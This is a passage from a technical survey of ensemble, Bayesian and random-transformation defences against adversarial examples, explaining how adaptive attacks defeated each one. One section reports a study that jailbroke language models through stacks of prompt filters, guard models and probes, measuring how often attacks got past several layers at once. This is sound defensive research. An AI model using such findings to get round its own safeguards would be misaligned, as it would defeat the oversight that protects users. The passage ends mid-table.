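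Later evidence for a single shared subspace is weaker. *PubDef* (2023) examined 264 adversarial versions of each of three CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence of a low-dimensional subspace, but only for versions built against models trained to be robust.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because of patterns in the data. These patterns predict an image's class well, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them, and training only for accuracy encourages any model to use them. To test this, the researchers altered images until a ResNet-50 assigned them to a different class, relabelled them with that class, and trained five other architectures on the result. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on ordinary test images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred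 from the ResNet-50. On this account, averaging helps only if the averaged models rely on different patterns, which ordinary training does not encourage.

In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues built an attack without using any model. They moved images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, by a fixed L2 distance of 4. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Since the direction comes from the data, training another model with a new seed does not remove it.

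The other experiment shows that transfer is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues added a pattern to two central pixels of each digit so that the product of their values indicated the class. A quadratic model used this product, which a linear model cannot do. Without the pattern, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. With it, both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other.

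Even then, an attacker could fool both models by combining the two changes. If the changes affect different pixels, an L-infinity budget allows both in full. Under an L2 budget, combining k equally large changes at right angles produces a change √k times as long as each one. Members with entirely separate weaknesses can therefore force an attacker to make a larger change, but they don't make an attack impossible, so even training an ensemble to be diverse can offer only limited protection.

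### Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian neural network is also a kind of ensemble. It has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, rather than a single set of weights. The posterior gives higher probability to weights that fit the training data. To classify an image, the network samples many sets of weights and averages their predictions. An approximation that needs less computation leaves dropout on after training, so that each run uses a different random part of the network.

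Several research teams reported that this kind of averaging made networks robust. Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues expected this because, in theory, the input gradients of the sampled networks should cancel out on real images when data is unlimited. In their MNIST experiments, networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely, kept 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. PGD, a many-step attack, therefore did less damage than the one-step FGSM, which is one of the standard signs of a faulty test.

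Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three faults in the code. It twice applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Very large scores caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. The attack also averaged the gradients of the members' separate losses instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. A few badly wrong members can make the average loss very large even while the averaged prediction is still right. After Feng and colleagues corrected these faults, accuracy under PGD fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.19%, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for a faster approximation of the posterior.

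Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods on three sets of images. PGD with 40 steps, using ten sampled networks at each step, reduced accuracy to below 7% in every case. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the Bayesian networks kept between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, and an ordinary network kept 4.7%. They found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller budgets either. They do not dispute the theory for unlimited data, but they do dispute that it explains how real networks behave.

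Newer Bayesian defences account for the attacker during training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) fits the distribution over weights to attacked inputs. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) reports that, for linear regression, a posterior based on worst-case losses is consistently more robust than the ordinary one. Both methods are closer to adversarial training than to the original idea that averaging alone would be enough.

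### Using disagreement to detect attacks

An ensemble can also refuse to answer when its members disagree. This is a stricter test than averaging, because the attacker has to make nearly all the members give the same wrong answer. Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector of this kind based on dropout. It runs the network L times on an image, with a different random pattern r of dropout each time, and computes

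U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²,

where Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run. U is the total variance of the probabilities, and is zero when every run gives the same result. The detector rejects any image for which U exceeds a threshold.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors and considered all but this dropout-based one completely broken. It caught an attack that ignored the detector 75% of the time on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught their first adaptive attack, which combined the classifier and the detector in one function, 60% of the time. They then fixed several dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and added up the losses so that all of them would give the target class. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

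The attack needed larger changes than before. On MNIST, the average L2 length rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't necessarily raise accuracy at a standard perturbation budget. A change of 8/255 to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.7, so that budget may still be more than the attack needs.

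Feng and colleagues tested detection at standard budgets with newer Bayesian methods. Their attack first altered each image to make the ensemble misclassify it, then used another 40 steps to lower the ensemble's uncertainty. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50%. Ten of the eleven combinations of method and dataset scored between 17% and 42%, because the detector tended to reject clean images before attacked ones. The eleventh, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, scored 60%.

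Carlini and Wagner attributed the partial success of dropout to transfer. An image that fools the network under almost any dropout pattern is about as hard to build as one that fools a separately trained network, and on MNIST 90% of their images did the latter. They suggested that a detector based on randomness might work if someone found a way to eliminate transfer between models.

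## Ensembles whose members are trained to differ

If averaging fails because the members share weaknesses, an obvious fix is to train members that don't. Several research teams have tried this by training the members together and adding a term to the loss that grows as they become more alike. Depending on the method, the members must differ in their predictions, their gradients, the features they use, or the tasks they perform. Some of these methods make attacks transfer much less often, but most of the claimed robustness has disappeared against attackers who can see every member.

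### Different predictions

Training accurate networks to make different mistakes would make them less accurate. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) left each member's top prediction alone and trained the members to divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong classes. Given a photograph of a dog, one member might give small probabilities to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat. An attack that makes the first member answer "ship" should then be less likely to make the second answer "ship" too.

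To measure this, they remove the true class from each member's list of probabilities and scale the rest to length one. These vectors form the columns of a matrix M, and the diversity of the ensemble is

ED = det(MᵀM).

For two members this equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 when both members divide the leftover probability in the same proportions, and 1 when no wrong class gets probability from both. The method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

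Σₖ Jₖ − α·H(p̄) − β·log ED,

where Jₖ is the ordinary loss of member k, p̄ is the ensemble's average prediction and H is its entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the loss would be lowest when every member gave the true class a probability of one, and there would be no leftover probability to divide.

An ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained this way was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary ensemble, at 93.4% against 93.2%. Under PGD with ε = 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary ensemble.

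ADP was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. They saw nothing in its loss that would hide gradients, and suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early, because PGD had taken only ten small steps. Running PGD until it converged reduced accuracy to 10%, and repeating it from new starting points brought that down to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0%. Pang and colleagues had tried seven attacks, but three were close variants of one another, so if one failed the others were likely to fail too.

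Verma and Swami (2019) gave each member a different question to answer. They assigned every class a codeword of M bits and trained network i to predict bit i. One network might have to separate cats, ships and trucks from everything else, while the next divides the classes another way. If pᵢ(x) is the output of network i and A_j is the codeword of class j, the ensemble returns the class with the closest codeword:

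f(x) = argmin_j ‖(p₁(x), …, p_M(x)) − A_j‖₂.

The codewords assigned to the classes form an error-correcting code. If every two codewords differ in at least d bits, the ensemble still finds the right class when fewer than d/2 bits are wrong. Such codes work well against random errors, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip, and needs to flip only about half of those where the true class's codeword differs from that of one other class.

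Verma and Swami reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure can't be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues traced the error to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient calculation numerically unstable. When they left these operations out of the attack, accuracy fell below 20%, and routine refinements brought it below 5%.

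They also attacked EMPIR, a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their numbers with two to four bits. Running PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, even though the average only roughly approximates the vote.

### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients directly. If two members' loss gradients point the same way, a change that raises one member's loss will probably raise the other's. They measured the alignment of members a and b by the cosine of the angle between their gradients,

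cos(g_a, g_b) = g_a·g_b / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖),

and combined the pairs into a gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(g_a, g_b)).

GAL smoothly approximates the largest cosine among all the pairs, which would be harder to minimise directly. Training minimises the members' average loss plus λ·GAL, and a larger λ increases diversity but lowers clean accuracy.

GAL was tested only against transfer attacks, in which the attacker knew the architecture and the training data but had to build the attack on a substitute ensemble. Compared with an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, GAL raised accuracy under the most successful attack from 8.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.03, but only from 3.2% to 11.7% at ε = 0.09. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

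Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but the gradients of a larger ensemble can't all oppose one another. For N members, the average cosine between the gradients of different members is at least −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five members. This is because, when the gradients are scaled to length one, the squared length of their sum is N plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs of different members, and a squared length can't be negative. Most of the available improvement therefore comes from making the gradients perpendicular. Liu and colleagues had already found nearly perpendicular gradients in ordinary ImageNet networks, and their many-step attack still fooled every member.

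Many steps help because GAL controls the gradients only at the training images, and they may be quite different a short distance away. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient of member 2's loss can change (its Lipschitz constant). For any change δ,

J₂(x + δ) ≤ J₂(x) + ∇J₂(x)·δ + (L/2)‖δ‖².

If δ follows the gradient of member 1 and the two gradients are perpendicular, the middle term is zero. The last term can still be large if L is large, so the attack may transfer. TRS, a method from 2021, therefore penalises both alignment between the gradients and large values of L. *LOTOS* (2024), which proposes making members differ layer by layer, reports that TRS outperformed the earlier methods.

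According to *LOTOS*, DVERGE (2020) uses an adversarial training objective to make the members' weak features more diverse. These features are the easily reversed patterns to which Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer. Later methods also combine diversity with adversarial training, which makes it harder to tell how much of their robustness comes from diversity.

### One change that fools every member

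A transfer test measures how often an image built to fool one member also fools another. An attacker who can see both members can search directly for an image that fools both, and needs only one. Low transfer shows that such images are rare among those built against a single member, but one may still exist within the budget.

Perpendicular gradients make it only moderately harder to fool all the members at once, for the same reason that entirely separate weaknesses do. If the gradients are equally long, then to a first approximation an attack on two members under a shared L2 budget has 71% of the effect on each that it would have on that member alone, and an attack on five has 45%. Ordinary networks often fail under perturbations far smaller than the budget allows, so the weakened attack usually still succeeds.

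In *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) proved that any image that fools the average of two members must fool at least one of them. Fooling one can be enough if that member gives the wrong label a high enough probability. For an image of a dog, if one member gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 3%, and the other gives "cat" 30% and "dog" 60%, the average is 62.5% for "cat" and 31.5% for "dog". Bui and colleagues concluded that reducing transfer is not enough, and also trained each member on adversarial examples. They describe GAL as still vulnerable to white-box attacks.

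The same problem arises when a system combines different defences. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. They measured the average L2 change needed to defeat three combinations.

The first was feature squeezing, which classifies an image along with two copies, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Its designers expected the two methods to complement each other, since colour reduction removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, the attack needed an average change of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the combination. On CIFAR-10, the combination was easier to defeat than colour reduction alone, requiring an average change of 0.60 rather than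 0.95.

The second combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. The attack needed a change only 6% larger to fool all the relevant members with high confidence than to fool a single network.

The third ensemble combined three detectors from unrelated papers and rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. The average change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18, which was still invisible. Images built to evade one of the detectors evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, but He et al. found images that evaded all three by including all of them in the attack.

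In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) studied ensembles whose members each see a different transformation of the image. Some transformations, such as flips and rotations, are reversible, so an attacker can work out a change to the transformed image and map it back to the original. On average, 59.7% of PGD examples transferred between members trained on reversible transformations. Attacking only the member whose examples transferred best reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%.

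With irreversible transformations, such as blurring and compression, the ensemble kept about 50%, and adding more members of this kind made little difference. But Liao and colleagues tested these ensembles only with transferred attacks, because they could not map the changes back through the transformations. An attack with approximate gradients, as in BPDA, might have reduced the figure further.

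Weak tests of combined defences still appear. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected a simulated driving agent by cleaning its 25-number description of the traffic in three ways and averaging the results. Under FGSM in a highway scenario, the average collision rate fell from 0.50 to 0.09, while each method alone reduced it only to about 0.25. However, they computed the attack on the undefended agent, so the experiment shows that averaging helps against an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning, but doesn't test one who does.

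### Mixing transformers with convolutional networks

Architecture can make members differ without a special training penalty. A convolutional network builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured the transfer of adversarial examples among vision transformers, ResNets and Big Transfer models, convolutional networks pretrained on a much larger image collection.

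On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, adversarial images built against one ResNet fooled a larger ResNet 87% of the time but a large transformer only 5% of the time. Images built against that transformer fooled the two ResNets 13% and 15% of the time. Differences in architecture can't fully explain these results, because images built against Big Transfer models, which are convolutional like the ResNets, fooled the ResNets only 7% to 9% of the time.

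Mahmood and colleagues then paired a transformer with a Big Transfer model and chose one of the two at random to classify each input. The pair kept a clean accuracy of 98.2% on CIFAR-10. They tested it against two black-box attackers:

- The first could submit 10,000 queries per image. Compared with a single model, the pair's robust accuracy was 66.5 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10, 73 points higher on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet.
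- The second had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labelled them by querying the pair, and trained a substitute on the result. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model.

The random choice may account for part of the first gain, because the same image can get different answers on different queries. Tramèr and colleagues note that two other query-based attacks do poorly against randomised defences. The second attacker's best substitute was a single transformer. An attack built against a transformer and a convolutional network together would be a harder test, since images that fool several models tend to transfer better.

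White-box attackers removed most of the protection. On ImageNet, the best single-model attack on the transformer always succeeded, and the images it produced also fooled the Big Transfer model 26.3% of the time. If the defence chose between the two models at random, that attack would succeed 63.15% of the time, which suggests a robust accuracy of about 37%. But when Mahmood and colleagues combined the gradients of both models in one attack, it succeeded 91.8% of the time, reducing robust accuracy to about 8%.

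The combined attack succeeded 84.4% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 74.0% on CIFAR-10. The 26% failure rate on CIFAR-10 may overstate the pair's robustness, because the attack gave the two models fixed weights, which Mahmood and colleagues note an attacker could optimise. Mixing architectures therefore gives real protection as long as the models stay secret and attackers cannot build good substitutes for them.

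### Layered safeguards for language models

Developers of language models often surround a model with several safeguards, such as a filter on the prompt, a second model that judges prompts and responses, and a probe that reads the first model's internal activations. They hope that one layer will catch what another misses. If two safeguards miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful prompts, the share that gets past both is

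p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each misses 70%, independent safeguards would together miss 49%, but with a correlation of 0.6 they would miss about 62%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this dependence. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked each safeguard separately on 100 harmful requests, adapting the attack to it. One safeguard, a guard model trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses, blocked almost everything. The other six tended to let through the same requests, with pairwise correlations from 0.488 to 0.646.

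The safeguards may not be the cause of the shared blind spots that those figures suggest. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the correlation between runs averaged 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation among the six.

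Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards as one combined system. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks got past the other six layers, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. Based on the share of requests that had got past every one of the six in separate attacks, the expected figure would have been 47%. None of the four pairs they assembled let through a smaller share of attacks than its stronger member did alone.

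They attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers. Chance probably explains part of it too. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests, so by the formula above, two runs with a correlation of 0.62 would both succeed on only about 67%. Requiring success in six separate attacks therefore makes a stack look stronger even if its layers add nothing. Under either explanation, separate tests overestimate the strength of the whole stack.

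The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and all seven layers together let through 2%, so the other six layers added little measurable protection. This first attack recombined stock sentences. When a language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19% got past the guard model, even though the attack tried only about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

Adding layers also made the system less useful. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, although only 60 of them had been refused by any safeguard on its own. With Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023 that refuses harmful requests more readily, too few attacks succeeded to compare pairs of safeguards. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, again more than the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test larger or commercial models, so the exact rates may not apply to current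 systems.

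## Voting over repeated judgments of one image

People move their eyes several times a second, so they judge an object from many slightly different glimpses. Several research teams have tried to give image classifiers a similar advantage. One network classifies several versions of an image, such as crops, rescaled copies or noisy copies, and the system combines the answers by voting or averaging. Unlike an ensemble, this requires training and storing only one network. Goodfellow listed the idea among the failed defences in 2015 without giving any figures, but many figures are now available from later experiments.

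### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a network misjudges each view of an image with probability p, independently of the other views. If n views vote and n is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ_{k>n/2} C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k views out of n.

| Error rate of one view | Eleven votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | below 0.01% |
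| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 70% | 92% | above 99.99% |

With an error rate of 30% per view, a majority vote over eleven views is wrong only 8% of the time, but if an attacker raises the rate to 70%, it is wrong 92% of the time. Voting makes the more likely side win more often, and adding votes strengthens this effect. The formula counts all wrong answers as one side. With many classes, the wrong votes may split and let the true class win with less than half the votes, but an attacker can prevent this by pushing every view towards the same wrong class.

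*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) tests voting on a network with random noise added to its layers. On CIFAR-10, a vote over 50 runs was about eight percentage points more accurate than a single run under a weak attack, but less accurate than a single run under a strong attack.

The independence assumption holds for randomly chosen views of any one image x, but the share q(x) of all possible views that the network gets wrong differs between images. With enough votes, the system is wrong almost exactly when q(x) is above one half. If the average error is 30% because the network gets every view of 30% of images wrong and every view of the rest right, voting doesn't help at all.

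An attacker chooses the image and so influences q(x). All the views pass through the same network and carry the same perturbation, so the attacker can use EOT to find one change that works on most of them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) describes such a defence as an ensemble whose members share all their parameters. The attacker works on a sample of the members and needs the result to transfer to the rest. Randomised smoothing also votes over noisy copies, but it has a proven limit on how far a small change can shift the vote.

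### Crops and fixations

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues tested the idea on ImageNet with three well-known networks. They attacked each full image with the smallest change that caused an error, then ran the network on part of the image. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five most likely labels.

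AlexNet, one of the three networks, scored 78.4% on unaltered images and 0.5% on attacked ones. Cropping the attacked image to a hand-drawn box around the object brought accuracy back to 78.0%, but a deployed system wouldn't have that box. Averaging over three crops, centred where a separate model predicted people would look, gave 70.8%. The other two networks recovered to 83% with the hand-drawn box and to 79–82% with the predicted locations.

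Luo and colleagues explained the recovery with a local version of the linear account. If T is the crop, η is the adversarial change and the network is nearly linear around the object, the score after cropping is roughly

w·T(x) + w·T(η).

The network has learned to recognise objects at many positions and scales, so the first term stays about the same. It has not learned to do this for the adversarial change η, so moving or rescaling η disrupts its alignment with the weights w. Voting contributed little, since one randomly shifted crop did almost as well as ten.

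The choice of attack makes these results look better than they are. As in the early tests of transfer, the smallest successful change barely crosses the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance may undo it. The attacker could defeat the crops by making the change about five to eight times as large.

The attacker also had to commit to one view in advance. When Luo and colleagues computed the change for the cropped object itself, accuracy fell to 2–3%, but shifting the crop slightly at random raised it to 77–83%. They concluded that a defender can always avoid the attack by choosing a different crop from the attacker's. This assumes that the attacker doesn't optimise over all the crops the defender might choose. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, noted that the method had not yet been shown to work against more powerful attacks.

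### Moving cameras and printed objects

In July 2017, researchers similarly argued that an attacker would find it hard to fool a self-driving car, because its camera sees a sign from many distances and angles. In OpenAI's reply of 17 July, *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A network had labelled an altered photograph of a cat "desktop computer", but labelled it a cat again after a zoom of 1.002. That zoom widens a 299-pixel-wide image by about 0.6 of a pixel.

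Athalye removed this fragility to zoom by optimising one altered image against a large set of random rescalings. The image fooled the network at every scale in the intended range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation produced an image that also fooled the network under those changes.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and tested each result under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, brightness, noise and shift. The network assigned the altered photographs to the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time and to the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

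They then applied the method to the surface colours of three-dimensional models, treating the camera angle, distance and lighting as the random transformation. Across 200 combinations of object and target class, the network classified an average of 83.4% of simulated views as the target class.

Two of the objects were 3D-printed in colour, and the optimisation accounted for the printing process's colour errors. The network classified a printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, as some other wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in two. It classified a printed baseball as espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in ten. A majority vote over the photographs would have been wrong for both objects.

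An attacker generally has to make a larger change to cover a wider range of views and other transformations. Some of the changes were noticeable, although people could still recognise the objects. The experiments show that a moving camera isn't enough protection, but they don't give a robust accuracy at a standard ε, because they limited the change with a penalty on visible colour differences instead of a fixed ε.

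### Random resizing, cropping and mixing

A defender can also create the different views artificially. Xie and colleagues enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a blank frame of 331 pixels. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The defence came second in a robustness competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2017.

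Xie and colleagues' strongest attack optimised an image against a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". In the 2018 re-evaluation of nine defences, Athalye and colleagues sampled new combinations at each step instead of listing them all. Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class every time. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defence was wrong in all ten of ten runs. The original attack was weaker because it had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations.

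Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations: cropping and rescaling the image, reducing the number of colour levels, applying JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling in the gaps, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The best of these kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in their tests. They considered it particularly important that the attacker could not know which random choices the defence would make. Athalye and colleagues needed to know only the distribution of those choices. They used EOT for the random steps and BPDA for the steps without a useful derivative, and reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The patch-based defence may still be a little stronger when the attacker doesn't know exactly how it assembles the patches.

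Mixup inference creates views of an image by blending it with other images, then averages the predictions. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it in 2020, along with twelve other defences. They attacked the whole procedure directly, including the blending, because the blended image is still a smooth function of the input.

### The barrage of random transforms

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff et al. (2019) combined many transformations that attackers had already defeated individually. Their defence, BaRT, selects up to ten from a pool of 25, including swirling, blurring, JPEG compression and colour changes, and applies them in random order and at random strengths. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work under attack, even when the attacker used both BPDA and EOT.

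Raff et al. argued that no single change to an image can work against so many combinations. As evidence, they reported that the average absolute cosine between successive PGD steps fell from 0.28 without transformations to 0.016 with ten, so the attack was moving almost at random. But the cosine would also fall if good directions existed and the attack estimated them badly.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that Raff et al.'s gradient estimates were bad. Raff et al. had obtained them by training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. In these networks, an output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop that moves pixels much further.

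Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because its code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 88.1%. An attack using the imitation networks reduced accuracy to 52.3%, and one that treated every transformation as if it did nothing reduced it to 36.5%. An attack that used exact gradients where they existed and the imitation networks for the other transformations reduced it to 25.2%.

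BaRT's designers had not justified their choice of settings, and a better version might have resisted attack, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest one they could. They started with 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth alternatives, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly the defence applied each one. This version's accuracy was 89.0% without an attack, 85.5% under AutoAttack combined with EOT, 70.8% under a standard EOT attack, and 6.3% under the attack Sitawarin and colleagues designed.

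The new attack worked better mainly because its gradient estimates varied less from one sample of views to the next. The standard version computes a separate loss for each view and averages the losses. Feng and colleagues found the same fault in an attack on Bayesian networks. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the class scores over the views, then raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the true class. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which carry information directly past some layers, and used momentum to average out noise over successive steps. The attack left accuracy at 51% without momentum, and at 23% with momentum but neither of the other changes.

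The defence did better on CIFAR-10. At the usual budget of 8/255, the tuned version kept 29.9% accuracy under the new attack and 33.8% under standard EOT. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) gives a similar figure, 29%, and describes BaRT as one of the few defences that still showed robustness against tailored attacks. This is well above the 0% of an ordinary network, but two adversarially trained networks in the same comparison kept 45.3% and 46.9% with about the same clean accuracy. The 29.9% figure may also be too high, because the new attack needed more than a thousand steps before its progress levelled off, and a better attack might find more errors.

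### The retry problem

A randomised defence may give different answers to the same image, so an attacker who fails can send the image again. If each query produces an error with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a classifier mislabels 30% of the random views of an image, a defence that uses one view per query has a 97% chance of being fooled at least once in ten tries. A majority vote over eleven views lowers the chance of an error to 8% per query, but the chance of at least one error is still about 56% over ten queries and 98% over fifty. Using 101 votes would make retrying this image almost pointless, but every query would need proportionally more computation.

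A defender could instead compute the random choices from the image, so that identical images get identical answers. But an attacker can still get new random choices by changing one pixel by one brightness step. If the defender uses the same fixed views for every image, retrying stops working, but a white-box attacker can optimise against those views.

The published accuracy of a randomised defence is usually an average over its random choices, which hides this problem. Sitawarin and colleagues tested their tuned defence with AutoAttack and found an average accuracy of 85.5%. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when they counted an image as broken after a single misclassification at any point in the attack. They point out that the best attack under this second rule would differ from EOT, since the attacker no longer cares about the average.

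How much this matters depends on the application. A filter for illegal images has failed if one of fifty uploads gets through, while a car that misclassifies one video frame may classify the next correctly.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that combined noisy views with votes from inside the network. They took the idea from microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements usually explained as keeping the image on the retina from fading. They suggested that these movements may also make human vision more robust.

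Their system makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square. It adds noise to each copy, enlarges it to full size and adds noise again. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly varies its contrast and colour. The network learns to classify all four copies stacked as one input, with 12 colour channels instead of three.

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method, the votes come from the network's layers. They trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's output and found that attacks on the final answer barely affected most of the earlier layers. If an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on one group of layers (early, middle or late) mostly failed to fool the other groups. A vote across layers should therefore force an attacker to fool all three groups at once.

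One very confident layer could outweigh the rest in an ordinary average, as one member can in an ensemble, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a different rule, CrossMax. Let Zᵢ꜀ be the score that layer i gives to class c.

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class scores zero and no layer can dominate through large numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class can win through one extreme score.
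3. Give each class its third-highest remaining score across the layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

The last step of CrossMax is modelled on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. It uses each class's third-highest score across layers, so extreme support from one or two layers can't raise the class's final score. For separately trained networks, it uses the median instead. On an ensemble of ten such networks, with ε = 4/255, CrossMax kept 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was at most 4% when the first two steps were left out or reversed.

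The full system, without adversarial training, kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack's version for randomised models at 8/255. The best adversarially trained models at the time had 73.7% and 42.7%. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies alone gave 41%, adding votes across layers raised this to 53%, and combining three complete systems gave 72%. These CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so each has a sampling error of about four percentage points.

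The changes needed to fool the system often looked like the target class. This seemed to be independent evidence of robustness, because adversarially trained networks have the same property and a defence that only hides its gradients would not be expected to have it.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, nevertheless found severe gradient masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, which largely disappeared when they averaged over the random choices. The original evaluation also passed Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test only 60% of the time, so it often missed adversarial examples known to exist.

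They trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 images from each collection at 8/255. Each PGD attack in the table adds to the one above it.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
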